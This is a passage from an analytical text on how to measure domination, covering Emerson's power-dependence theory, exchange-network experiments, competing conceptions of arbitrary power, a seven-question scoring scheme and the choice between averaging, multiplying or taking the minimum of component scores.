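Emerson's main idea is that people have power over others by controlling things the others want. Party A's dependence on party B, which Emerson writes as Dab, rises with how much A wants the things B can provide or withhold. It falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of the alternative. This dependence is close to an exit cost, but Emerson doesn't specify exactly how the two factors combine.

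A's power over B, written Pab, is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson then equates each side's power with the other side's dependence:

Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

Like Pettit's standby control, this power exists even if A never makes a demand. It can also extend from one area of life to another. For example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow them into crime.

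Emerson argues that power belongs to a relationship, not a person. Someone can dominate one person and defer to another, and these relationships can form a circle. Suppose a newspaper editor has power over a mayor, who worries about coverage. The mayor has power over a builder, who needs permits, and the builder has power over the editor because he owns the newspaper's offices and could refuse to renew the lease. No ranking of the three by power would fit all these relationships. An assessor should therefore expect imbalance scores to apply to pairs, and not assume that they can be combined into an overall ranking.

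A relationship is balanced when A's power over B (Pab) equals B's power over A (Pba). Otherwise, the difference is the stronger party's power advantage. People in a balanced relationship can still have power over each other. Emerson compares two casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, who committed a murder together in Chicago in 1924. He treats both relationships as balanced, but Leopold and Loeb had far more control over each other than casual friends do.

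Nadia, the laboratory technician, has an exit cost of $8,400 over a year, which on Emerson's definition is also the hospital's power over her. If replacing her would cost the hospital $6,000, that is her power over it, and the hospital's power advantage is only $2,400.

The dollar figures misleadingly make the two sides look almost evenly matched. Nadia's loss would be 17.5% of her combined savings and annual pay. If the hospital's annual budget is $60 million, its loss would be 0.01% of that. Comparing losses as shares of each side's resources gives a more plausible picture, but it is also biased, because it makes a large organisation seem to depend on hardly anyone. If the power-holder is Nadia's manager, the assessor should ask what the manager would lose by running a laboratory short of staff.

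### Four ways to reduce an imbalance

Emerson uses two children, A and B, to illustrate how an imbalance arises. They are each other's only playmates and take turns choosing games. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. A now needs B less, while B needs A as much as before, so A gradually gets his way more often. Neither A nor B has changed, so an assessor who studied only the two of them would miss the cause.

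Since each side's dependence has two factors, there are four ways to restore the balance:

1. B comes to care less about what A controls, for instance by losing interest in playing with other children.
2. B finds another source, for instance by making friends with C.
3. A comes to care more about what B controls. Emerson thinks this is why groups give status to their most sought-after members, who could most easily leave.
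4. A loses other sources. If B and C agree to deal with A only as a pair, A can no longer play one off against the other.

Emerson's example of the fourth is workers forming a union. Suppose Nadia and the other 39 technicians form one, and a joint walkout would close the laboratory and cost the hospital $6 million, or 10% of its budget. Nadia's exit cost is still 17.5% of her resources. But if the union would strike on her behalf, the hospital now has to weigh a 10% loss against what it could gain by mistreating her.

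The first way is awkward for measurement. Emerson describes a young woman with a strict upbringing who badly wants to date, and a man who sometimes takes her out, sees other women too, and starts pressing her for sex. If she revises her moral views so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson calls cost reduction, he has as much power over her as before and she is still exposed to his next demand. If she gives up on dating and puts her energy into a career instead, his power over her falls.

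By that reasoning, people who have lowered their hopes under long oppression are also less dependent. An assessor who accepts people's stated wants will therefore find less domination among people who have given up more. As with the ignorability test, the assessor can imagine a subject who still wants what these people have given up, and base the estimate on the aims of similar people who are free of the power-holder.

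### What the experiments found

In two experiments, Emerson found that people conformed more to a group when they had more invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them. Later researchers tested his theory by having participants bargain in small networks. Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016) review this work in *Social Exchange Networks* and trace the usual design to a 1983 experiment by Karen Cook, Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi.

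The experimenters randomly assign each participant to a position in the network for the whole experiment, so a lasting difference between positions is unlikely to come from the participants' personalities. Linked participants negotiate over how to divide a fixed number of points, and if they don't agree before time runs out, both get nothing. In most of these experiments each person can make only one deal per round. The 1983 experiment used five positions and restricted what participants knew, so that ideas about fairness would affect the bargaining less.

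A person's position in a network can affect their bargaining power. Suppose Ann and Carl can each deal only with Bea, and Bea can make one deal per round to divide 24 points. If she splits the points 12–12 with Ann, Carl gets nothing, so next round he has reason to offer her 14. Ann then has reason to offer 16, and the bidding can go on until Bea gets nearly all the points.

Cook and Yamagishi's equi-dependence theory gives the same answer with algebra. It measures a person's dependence on a deal as what they get from it minus what they could get from their best alternative, and predicts the split at which both sides are equally dependent. Say Ann gets *x* points and Bea gets 24 − *x*. Ann has no alternative, so her dependence is *x*. Carl will offer Bea the same terms, so Bea's dependence is (24 − *x*) − (24 − *x*) = 0. These are equal only if *x* is 0. If Ann and Carl could also deal with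 each other, everyone would have an equally good alternative, and the theory would predict a 12–12 split.

In 1988 Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton proposed an index that needs only a map of who can deal with whom. The formula, as given in Centrality Zoo's *Graph theoretic power index*, is:

power index = m1 − m2 + m3 − m4 + …

Here m1 is the number of one-step paths from a position, m2 the number of two-step paths, and so on, counting only paths that do not intersect. Paths with an odd number of steps raise the score, because someone one step away is a possible partner, and paths with an even number lower it, because someone two steps away competes for that partner. Bea has two one-step paths and nothing longer, so she scores 2. Ann has a one-step path to Bea and a two-step path through Bea to Carl, so she scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does Carl.

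In a line of five people, the person in the middle has two possible partners but scores 2 − 2 = 0, the same as the people at the ends, who have only one. The other two each score 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The middle person is weak because both of her partners can turn to someone at the end of the line who has nobody else to deal with. For the same reason, an assessor shouldn't treat a worker as secure just because two employers might hire her. If each employer has many applicants with nowhere else to go, she has little bargaining power.

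Cook and Emerson had already tested the other half of the definition, how much people want what the other side controls. In their 1978 experiment everyone had the same number of partners, but in some networks deals with the central person were worth more than other deals. The central person had a lasting advantage in those networks, but the gap in earnings almost disappeared in networks where all deals were worth the same. In 1984, Cook and Gillmore let the two weaker people in a three-person network join forces. Pairs were more likely to do so when the imbalance was greater, and those that did split the profit almost evenly with the stronger person, which supports the fourth of Emerson's balancing processes.

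The size of a power difference is harder to predict than its direction. In a line of four people, the 1988 index gives everybody a score of 1. But if the two in the middle deal with each other, the two at the ends get nothing, whereas a person in the middle always has someone to deal with. *The seeds of weak power* (Markovsky, Skvoretz and colleagues, 1993) extended the theory to cover such milder advantages, and experiments confirmed the predicted effects. In 2008, Willer and Pamela Emanuelson tested ten theories against each other. Neuhofer and colleagues report that the best one combined the path index with a measure of how strongly each person resists a poor deal, and that equi-dependence theory came ninth.

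In *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange*, Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) predicted that people would use their power less when they do each other favours, without knowing whether the other will return them, than when they negotiate. Their laboratory results supported the reasoning behind the theory but only some of its specific predictions. If people do use their power less when they trade favours, colleagues who do so may look more equal than they are.

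All of these experiments measure power by what participants earn, which depends on how far the stronger party uses that power. Bea might split every deal evenly out of fairness, even though she could demand almost everything. Republicans would regard her as they regard the kind master. An assessor can therefore use the experiments to learn which structures create power, but should not infer from generous terms that the stronger party has little power.

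### Imbalance and mutual dependence

A small imbalance does not mean that the subject is safe, because both sides may depend heavily on each other. Emerson takes the difference between the two dependences as the power advantage, and their average as the cohesion of the relationship, which other researchers call mutual dependence. Suppose an assessor scores dependence from 0 to 1 in two relationships:

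| | Subject's dependence | Power-holder's dependence | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Second pair | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second pair is less balanced, and a ratio would make the contrast larger, since 0.9 is only slightly more than 0.8 while 0.3 is three times 0.1. But the subject in the first pair is three times as dependent as the subject in the second. The first pair might be a small family firm and its bookkeeper of thirty years. She would struggle to find another job, and the firm could barely operate without her. The second might be a large retailer and a student who works there on Saturdays.

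If the family dismissed the bookkeeper in anger, they would suffer badly, but so would she. Her power to hurt them protects her only if they think ahead and care about the consequences. An assessor who recorded only the difference between her dependence and theirs would rank her as less dominated than the student. That ranking may be right if the family's need for her reliably restrains them, but the assessor cannot tell from the difference alone whether it does. The assessor should record both dependences and calculate the difference from them.

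High mutual dependence may also change how people behave. In *Commitment in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon tested a theory that people deal with each other more often when their power is equal or their total power is high, and that frequent dealings make them feel good and see themselves as a unit. According to the theory, they then stay together even when they have attractive alternatives, give each other small gifts and invest in joint ventures. If this holds outside the laboratory, it is harder to estimate dependency from quitting rates. The bookkeeper may stay because she can't afford to leave, or because she has grown attached to the family and would turn down a better job.

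### Is imbalance just dependency again?

Pamela Pansardi objects that dependency and power over someone may not be separate conditions. If the hospital's power over Nadia is her dependence on it, as in Emerson's notation, then an assessor who measures both her exit cost and the hospital's power measures the same thing twice. The imbalance is her dependence minus the hospital's, so the only new information it adds to her exit cost is how much the hospital needs her. Adding the imbalance to her exit cost in a total score would count that cost twice.

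The union example shows how much measuring imbalance can matter. Forming a union left Nadia's exit cost unchanged but reduced the gap between her share and the hospital's from about 17.5 percentage points to 7.5. An assessor who ignored imbalance would record no change unless the strike threat appeared elsewhere, for instance as a constraint on the hospital.

Power may not always equal dependence. In a town where the law obliges the only water company to supply every household at a fixed price, every household is highly dependent on the company, because nobody can live without water and leaving town would be expensive. But the company has little power over them because, unlike a landlord who can end a lease at will, it can't threaten to withhold what people need. The most it can decide is when to dig up the road.

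Emerson explains such limits with the example of a dean, whose authority he sees as power that a coalition has limited. The dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but if he ordered the professor to polish his car, the faculty would side with the professor. The water company's legal duty limits its power in a similar way, so the two components overlap completely only where the power-holder is free to withhold what the subject depends on.

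The assessor can first estimate the subject's exit cost, then ask which parts of that loss the power-holder could impose or threaten. They should then estimate the power-holder's exit cost and ask which parts of it the subject could impose or threaten. They should count a water company's legal duty to supply water only once, either as a limit on what the company can do or as a constraint that makes its power less arbitrary.

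### Does domination require unequal power?

The discussion so far has assumed that domination involves some imbalance of power. Andreas Schmidt argued in 2018 that people can dominate each other even if their power is equal. His example, quoted in MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?*, is a Wild West town where everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first almost certainly kills. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law punishes the killer.

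Equal power usually provides some protection, because each side can threaten to retaliate. In Schmidt's example it doesn't, because a dead person can't shoot back and nobody else will do it for them. Everyone in town therefore has equal and unconstrained power over everyone else's life. If domination is unconstrained power, everyone in town is dominated, but if it is a kind of unjust inequality of power, nobody is.

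MacRae defends the second view and argues that dropping the inequality condition would force theorists to give up much of what they say about domination. They often describe the dominated as subordinates or servants who cannot look others in the eye, but nobody in the town is anyone's inferior. They also use domination to explain what is wrong with the kind master, the decent husband in a patriarchal society and the benevolent despot, and MacRae doubts that this explanation can leave out inferior status. He also thinks that without the condition it is harder to say that domination is always objectionable.

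Two flatmates illustrate the last worry. Each could eat the other's food whenever they liked, and neither could prevent it. It would be strange for either to complain of domination. But the stakes are tiny, and someone who thinks domination comes in degrees can say that the flatmates dominate each other very slightly.

MacRae also claims, less convincingly, that equal power would not produce the pressure to ingratiate oneself that theorists associate with domination. In Schmidt's town, everyone has good reason to flatter a short-tempered neighbour. Ingham and Lovett's test of whether people can safely ignore a power-holder supports Schmidt here, because it does not depend on whether the power-holder is stronger than they are. If it became common knowledge that one gunslinger would never shoot anybody, people would stop watching what they said to him.

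A defender of the inequality condition could answer that power in the town isn't equal, because anyone who is asleep or facing the other way is vulnerable to anyone who is not. These advantages might even out over a year, but averaging over the year would hide the danger the townspeople would still face every night. This defense also depends on the period the assessor chose to score.

The literature has been moving away from requiring an imbalance of power for domination. MacRae quotes an older version of the *Domination* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that called domination an "unconstrained, unjust imbalance of power". Since its revision in September 2025, the entry has described imbalances only as typical of domination. Lovett required an imbalance in 2010, but according to MacGilvray's (2023) review of his 2022 book, *The Well-Ordered Republic*, he now defines domination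 without mentioning one, as "the uncontrolled ability to intentionally frustrate other people's choices".

MacRae's argument is strongest as a point about status, and Schmidt's as a point about exposure. A measure can distinguish the two by scoring each party's power over the other separately. In the Wild West, both scores would be high, and the assessor could add that neither party is subordinate to the other. Under slavery, one score would be very high and the other close to zero. Subtracting one score from the other would give zero for the Wild West, the same result as for two strangers with no power over each other.

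Under Lovett's newer definition, the subject's own power still matters, but only so far as it controls what the power-holder does. The technicians' ability to close the laboratory may well stop the hospital from mistreating Nadia. A gunslinger's gun counts for little if it doesn't stop his neighbour from firing first.

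## Measuring arbitrariness by rules, control or interests

Laws, courts, elections and sometimes the subject's own power can restrain a power-holder. To measure arbitrariness, an assessor has to find out which restraints exist and decide which ones count. Samuel Arnold and John Harris compare three ways of deciding this in *What is arbitrary power?* (2017). On the procedural conception, which Lovett defends, power is arbitrary to the extent that it is not constrained by effective, publicly known rules, procedures or goals. On the control conception, which Pettit has held in his later work, it is arbitrary to the extent that the people subject to it do not control it. On the interest-tracking conception, which Pettit held earlier and Arnold and Harris prefer, it is arbitrary to the extent that it is not forced to serve those people's interests.

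The evidence needed to assess whether a landlord's power to raise the rent is arbitrary depends on the conception used. On the procedural conception, the assessor reads the lease and the rent law, asks whether tenants know what they contain, and finds out what happened to landlords who broke them. On the control conception, the assessor asks whether tenants help to set the rent or can overturn an increase. On the interest-tracking conception, the assessor asks tenants what they want and checks whether the landlord would face consequences for ignoring it.

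### Rules that everyone knows

Blunt reads Lovett as requiring that everyone know the rules and that someone administer them impartially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the constraints must hold even if circumstances change widely, so a rule that a landlord follows only while flats are hard to let would count for little. A known goal can also constrain power in place of a rule. The US Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion, but on this view the central bank's power is not arbitrary so long as it is held accountable to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use.

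This evidence is fairly easy to collect because much of it is in statutes and court records. It is close to what Gowder (2018), in *Resisting the Rule of Men*, calls the weak version of the rule of law, which consists of regularity and publicity.

The best argument for the procedural conception comes from Lovett's *What counts as arbitrary power?* (2012). He imagines a group that has gained far more power than everyone else and uses it however it likes. The other groups are too weak to challenge its position, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. It agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. The weaker groups still have no say, but their members now know what a superior may not do to them and can expect a judge to stop it. This is an important gain, yet an assessor who counted only their share in making the rules would record no improvement.

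Lovett also wants to leave open whether democracy reduces domination. If domination meant a lack of popular control, democracy would reduce it by definition. A researcher using a procedural measure could instead test whether it does, by comparing democracies with well-administered autocracies.

In his 2010 book, Lovett accepted that, on this argument, even Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, or South African apartheid might cease to be dominating if officials showed "strict adherence to explicit rules and procedures". Blunt describes an idealised apartheid in which the white minority writes its discriminatory laws into a code and independent judges enforce it. A Black South African would know exactly which jobs, parks and beaches were closed to him and, unlike a slave, would not have to watch anyone's moods. Blunt argues that he is still dominated, because the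 white minority used arbitrary power to impose the code. He had no part in writing it and cannot challenge it.

Lovett replies that "domination" becomes less useful if it covers every injustice. Arnold and Harris answer that republicans treat freedom from domination as the core of justice, so saying that a rule removes domination is high praise. They doubt that a rule such as "expel minority students" deserves that praise. This objection is a bigger problem for Lovett's theory of justice than for a measure of domination. An assessor can report both that the rules leave little arbitrary power and that they are unjust, as long as nobody treats the first finding as a judgment of the regime.

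### Who decides alone

Christopher McCammon's idea of deliberative isolation, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, helps to show what a rule changes. Power is deliberatively isolated when the only check on it is the power-holder's own sense of what to do. *Arbitrary Power* (Ahmed 2024) quotes a passage in which the legal philosopher Gerald Postema has the wielder of such power say, "I will do this, because I can."

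Suppose a man may harass his neighbour however he likes. Then a reliably enforced rule allows him to put the neighbour in the stocks but forbids whipping. The neighbour is still badly off, but the man's power is less isolated because he no longer decides alone what to do to the neighbour.

A group can also make rules without giving others a say. Jim Crow laws excluded Black people from rule-making, so the rules expressed only white people's views. Rules that limit each member of such a group may still strengthen the group as a whole. The assessor therefore has to ask who took part in writing a rule, as well as which officials take part in decisions about applying it.

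Lovett moves some way towards this in his 2022 book, where he allows that "any sort of public constraint" on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might reduce domination. That could include a union contract or a reliably enforced custom, so the assessor has to look beyond statutes. Effert (2024) reports in a review of the book that Lovett has also given up the word "arbitrary", because he thinks it suggests unpredictability or unfairness and draws attention to how people use power, when what matters is that they could use it.

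According to Effert, Lovett now holds that the power to make law always involves some domination, even in a full democracy, because a majority is enough to change the law. That answers much of Blunt's objection, since an assessor can score the parliament that wrote the apartheid code as well as the officials who applied it. It also gives a fully democratic parliament a score above zero. Lovett defends democratic law-making by arguing that, when everyone can take part, laws that adapt to new circumstances can remove more domination than the power to make them creates.

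### Control by the people subject to the power

Pettit illustrates the control conception with a drinks cupboard. Andrea gives Bob the key and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can then stop her from drinking tonight, but he answers to her for how he does it, so his power over her is not arbitrary.

This conception is attractive because it explains what colonies gain from independence. The empire may have published all its laws and interfered less than the new government does. If people are freer anyway, it is because they now control the power that governs them. An assessor who looked only for published rules might find no difference between the two governments.

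Subjects' control over a power-holder may be less secure than it looks. Arnold and Harris point out that the neighbour with the key complies because he values the relationship, and that the government in another of Pettit's examples responds to its citizens because it fears a revolt. If the neighbour stopped caring, or the government decided that its citizens were too timid to revolt, the control would disappear. So the assessor should ask what the subjects' control depends on and whether the power-holder could remove it.

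A more serious problem is that no single citizen controls a modern state. Requiring only a fair share of control would make the test depend on moral judgments about fairness, but Pettit wanted assessors with different values to be able to agree on whether power is arbitrary.

Pettit answered in 2026 that citizens control the state together, and that their joint control also has to protect each of them. He separates three powers that a state might have over its people, which an assessor can check one at a time:

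- Corralling power is the power to keep people in the country against their will. A constitutional right to leave removes it.
- Discriminatory power is the power to treat like cases differently. General, stable laws and independent courts limit it.
- Discretionary power is the power to impose whatever uniform laws the government likes. Elections limit it, as does people's ability to contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

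To check that the individual is protected too, Pettit proposes a tough-luck test. When the government decides to build a prison near someone's home, for example, the system passes if she has good reason to think the decision was just tough luck and did not depend on the authorities' hostility or indifference to people like her. It can pass even if some officials were hostile, as long as the system, working properly, would have chosen the same site without them.

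An assessor could apply this test to a record of decisions, such as a government's choice of sites for 30 prisons. If land prices and road access explain the sites equally well in districts that voted for the government and those that voted against it, the districts that got prisons probably had bad luck. If most of the prisons are in opposition districts where land was more expensive and roads were worse, bad luck is probably not the explanation.

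The record of outcomes matters because equal votes are weak evidence of control. The philosopher Niko Kolodny counts two people's influence on an election as equal if their votes would be equally likely to decide it, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. He concedes that a persistent minority that never gets its way could meet this standard, as could voters in a gerrymandered district. Arnold and Harris object more generally that giving everyone a vote is only a fair procedure, and that a fair procedure can still produce a law that dominates someone.

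### Interests that the power has to serve

In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit (2006) gave the interest-tracking conception in a form that an assessor could use. One person interferes with another arbitrarily to the extent that nothing forces the interference to track the interests that the other is disposed to avow. He calls these interests "avowal-ready" rather than "avowal-worthy" because people would in fact state them, whether or not they ought to. He compares someone whose power is not arbitrary to the sailors who kept Ulysses tied to the mast, who were carrying out his own wishes.

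A person who is forced to track these interests differs from a kind master, who serves them only because he chooses to. Pettit also thinks the test differs for private and public power. A husband's power must track his wife's interests, while a state's power must track the interests its citizens share.

The interest-tracking conception can handle the hard case for Lovett, because a rule that expels minority students fails to serve their interests. Arnold and Harris also think that tracking people's interests gives them all the protection that control would. They consider someone who could either stay at home, where she has a say in the laws, or live under Sweden's laws. A defender of the control conception would say that in Sweden she depends on the politicians' generosity. They reply that if Sweden's laws effectively protect her interests, those laws already forbid officials to interfere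 arbitrarily, so she doesn't need anyone's generosity. This seems right as long as the laws last, but the reply assumes that they will, and a vote could help keep them in place.

Critics worry that measuring arbitrariness by interests turns domination into a theory of the common good. Arnold and Harris want power to track what is "good for all of us" as citizens. Lovett objects that once we know what that is, a separate concern about domination adds nothing. A defender can answer that a ruler might know the common good and still be free to ignore it. This answer defends the concept of domination but does not help much in measuring it, because people disagree about the common good, and two assessors with different politics could give the same ministry different scores.

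Asking people what they want, as Pettit's version requires, avoids this problem but creates another. He describes a society where a shared religious belief supports husbands' power over their wives, and people would not avow any common interest in reducing it. The state then has no authority to intervene, though Pettit thinks the wives may still be dominated. So an assessor should score the state and the husbands separately. To score a husband, the assessor should ask his wife in private about particular choices, such as taking a job or visiting her sister. She may support the marriage rules in general and still want things that her husband can refuse. If she has given up wanting them, her answers will make his power look less arbitrary than it is. The assessor can then substitute the wants of similar women who are free of such power, which is also the remedy for lowered hopes in measuring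 imbalance.

### Seven questions to score

The assessor can give a power-holder 0, 1 or 2 points on each of these questions for the choices and period under study. More points mean more constraint, and so less arbitrary power.

1. Is there a rule, procedure or goal that limits the power-holder? (0: no. 1: it covers some of the decisions. 2: it covers nearly all of them.)
2. Is it public? (0: few of the people concerned know it. 1: some do. 2: nearly all do.)
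3. Who enforces it? (0: nobody, or the power-holder. 1: someone who depends on the power-holder. 2: someone independent who has acted against breaches.)
4. Can the power-holder change it alone? (0: at will. 1: after a delay or with an ally's consent. 2: no.)
5. Can the subject contest a decision? (0: no. 1: only by showing that it broke the rule. 2: on any ground, including that the rule is bad.)
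6. Do the subjects share in making the rules or choosing the power-holder? (0: no. 1: unequally, or only as advisers. 2: equally, and no group always loses.)
7. Does the power-holder pay a price for ignoring what the subjects say they want? (0: no. 1: on some matters. 2: on nearly everything they care most about.)

The procedural score is the lowest of the first four answers, because a rule that is secret, unenforced or easy to rewrite constrains nobody, even if it scores well on the other questions. The control score is the average of questions 5 and 6, since either a vote or an appeal alone still gives people some control. The interest score is the answer to question 7.

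Consider three made-up power-holders who each decide where people live:

- A colonial housing office assigns flats under a published code that reserves the dry upper floors for settlers. Independent judges enforce the code, and the office cannot change it. The other tenants have no vote. They can appeal if the office breaks the code, but they mostly want dry flats, which the code denies them.
- The warden of an almshouse (a charity home for poor or elderly people) assigns rooms and sets the house rules as she likes. An independent inspector, following published standards that she cannot change, cuts her pay if rooms are cold, repairs are late or she moves anyone against medical advice. The residents say that these three things matter most to them, but they have no vote and no way to complain.
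- The residents' meeting of a housing cooperative settles each dispute by majority vote. Everyone has one vote, anyone can reopen a decision on any ground, and no group always loses. The only standing rule is the voting procedure, which the meeting itself applies and can change. Members have some reason to look after each other, because they may need each other's votes next month, but nothing protects a resident with unusual needs.

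| Power-holder | Procedural | Control | Interest-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing office | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Warden | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Residents' meeting | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each power-holder is the most constrained on one conception and the least constrained on another. The assessor can't settle the order by going with the majority of the conceptions either. On two of the three, the office is more constrained than the warden, on two the warden is more constrained than the meeting, and on two the meeting is more constrained than the office, so the majority ranking is circular. Averaging would produce a ranking, but that ranking would depend on how the assessor had spaced the points on each scale.

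The procedural score also depends on whom the assessor scores. The office gets the top score, but the settlers' council that wrote the code can rewrite it whenever it likes, so the council gets 0 on question 4 and therefore 0 on the procedural conception. Lovett and Blunt need not disagree here, because Lovett can accept that the council dominates the tenants even if the office doesn't. They would disagree again if a constitution stopped everyone, including the council, from changing the code. Both the office and the council would then have hardly any arbitrary power on the procedural conception, though the tenants would be no better housed and no more able to object.

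### What more data would settle

Some disagreements about these scores are factual. If court records showed that the colony's judges had never ruled against the housing office, even when it clearly broke the code, the answer to question 3 would fall to 0 and the office would drop from first to joint last on the procedural conception. Minutes of the residents' meetings would show whether the same few people keep losing, and interviews would show whether the almshouse residents want only what the inspector checks. Lovett's question about whether democracies leave people less exposed to unconstrained power is also factual, as long as the assessor doesn't count voting itself as a constraint.

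Other disagreements would remain even if everyone gave the same answers to all seven questions. Lovett and Blunt agree that the tenants of an idealised apartheid know the rules, that judges enforce them and that the tenants had no part in making them. They disagree about whether a secure but inferior position is a kind of domination or a different injustice. Whether a fair share of control is enough for the losing side in a vote is also a question of value, as is whether to go by what people say they want or by what would be good for them.

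If assessors publish their seven answers along with the scores, readers who hold another conception of arbitrariness can work out their own result. Publishing the answers also makes it easier to see what assessors disagree about. Two assessors who answer question 3 differently should go back to the court records. If they agree on every answer but still rank the power-holders differently, they disagree about how to measure arbitrariness, and more records won't settle that.

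## Combining dependency, arbitrariness and imbalance into one score

Suppose an assessor has chosen one conception of arbitrariness and scored four relationships on dependency, arbitrariness and power imbalance, each from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum possible). A domestic worker would have to leave the country if she quit, because her visa ties her to one employer. A unionised worker lives in a town with one employer, but his contract closely limits what the firm can do to him. A shopkeeper pays protection money to a gang that nobody restrains, though he could move his shop to another district. A subscriber keeps her messages and contacts on a dominant online service that can close her account under loosely written terms.

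The scores below are made up. The last three columns show three simple ways of turning them into a severity score.

| | Dependency | Arbitrariness | Imbalance | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic worker | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.648 | 0.8 |
| Unionised worker | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.144 | 0.2 |
| Shopkeeper | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.216 | 0.4 |
| Subscriber | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

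The domestic worker ranks first under the average, the product and the minimum. Under the average, the unionised worker and the shopkeeper tie for second and the subscriber ranks last. Under the product, the shopkeeper ranks second and the subscriber last. Under the minimum, the subscriber ranks second and the unionised worker last.

### What each rule assumes

An assessor who averages the scores assumes that 0.1 less arbitrariness makes up for 0.1 more dependency, however much there is of either. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that adding components also assumes that they don't interact. Its example is a group of acidifying pollutants that together damage plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Dependency and arbitrariness plausibly interact too, since being unable to leave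 matters more when the boss can do as he pleases.

The average also gives the wrong answer when a component is missing. In Lovett's 2010 account, all three components are necessary for domination. A long-term patient might score 0.9 on dependency and 0.9 on imbalance but 0 on arbitrariness, because her hospital has no discretion over her treatment. On that account nobody dominates her, yet her average is 0.6, higher than the subscriber's. The product and the minimum are both 0.

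Multiplying makes the effect of each component depend on the others. Another 0.1 of arbitrariness would add 0.072 to the unionised worker's product but only 0.025 to the subscriber's. Products of fractions are small, so an assessor may prefer to publish the cube root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the three components. This keeps the ranking the same and gives scores of 0.87, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.50, in the order of the table.

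Under the minimum rule, only the lowest component affects the score. If a second employer came to town and the unionised worker's dependency fell from 0.9 to 0.3, his score would stay at 0.2. The rule also assumes that 0.4 on dependency is as bad as 0.4 on arbitrariness, which is hard to defend when dependency is measured from bank balances and arbitrariness from court records.

A zero for imbalance should cancel the total only if domination requires unequal power, and Lovett no longer believes it does. Multiplying all three components would give Schmidt's equally matched gunslingers a score of 0, no matter how easily they could kill each other. An assessor who sides with Schmidt could multiply only dependency and arbitrariness. The four relationships would then score 0.72, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.25, and the unionised worker would drop from third place to last.

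### What kind of numbers the scores are

These calculations make sense only if the scores are on a suitable scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful, as with finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is a convention, as with degrees Celsius. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, as with length or money.

An exit cost given as a share of someone's resources is on a ratio scale. The scores of 0, 1 or 2 for each question about arbitrariness are ordinal, because nothing shows that the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are equal.

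Suppose a second assessor reads the same union contract and agrees that the unionised worker faces the least arbitrary power of the four, but scores it 0.45 instead of 0.2. An ordinal scale records only rank, so the two numbers carry the same information. But the worker's product is now 0.324, his average 0.72 and his minimum 0.45, and he scores higher than the shopkeeper under all three rules. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, call a comparison meaningless if relabelling of this kind can reverse it.

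An interval scale is enough for averaging the scores but not for multiplying them. If the assessor had started the arbitrariness scale at a lower point, so that everyone scored 0.2 more, every average would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. But the unionised worker's product would now be higher than the shopkeeper's, at 0.288 compared with 0.264.

The OECD handbook shows the same problem by dividing each country's temperature by that of the hottest country. Between 2003 and 2004, country A goes from 35°C to 35.9°C and the hottest country from 39°C to 40°C. A's share rises from 89.74% to 89.75% in Celsius but falls from 92.95% to 92.90% in Fahrenheit.

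Min-max normalisation, a common way of putting components on the same scale, works particularly badly when the components are then multiplied. It subtracts the lowest value in the group and divides by the range, so the lowest case gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Among these four relationships, the shopkeeper has the lowest dependency, the unionised worker the lowest arbitrariness and the subscriber the lowest imbalance. All three would get a product of 0, as if nobody dominated them.

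When the scales have a true zero, the product has an advantage over the average. Measuring every exit cost in months of pay instead of years multiplies every product by 12, which doesn't change the ranking. With the average, the same change would multiply the weight on dependency by 12, which could change the ranking.

### Lessons from the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index (HDI), a score for each country that combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it switched from an average to a geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas. With L, S and Y for life expectancy, schooling and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1, they are:

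old index = (L + S + Y) / 3

new index = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)

UNDP wanted to stop treating the three dimensions of the Human Development Index as perfect substitutes. The OECD handbook shows the difference between arithmetic and geometric means with two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

The geometric mean gives uneven component scores a lower total than even ones with the same arithmetic average. This penalises uneven performance in a development index, but in a domination index, where a high score is bad, it makes an uneven case look milder. That is right only if a low score on one component protects people from the other two.

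The formula also affects which reforms improve a score most. Adding a point to the uneven country's second indicator raises its score by 19%, but the same change raises the even country's by only 4%, so governments have a reason to work on their weakest area. With domination, where lower scores are better, a government would gain most by reducing whichever component is already lowest. Cutting the unionised worker's arbitrariness from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve the product of his scores, but cutting his dependency from 0.9 to 0.8 would lower it by only 11%.

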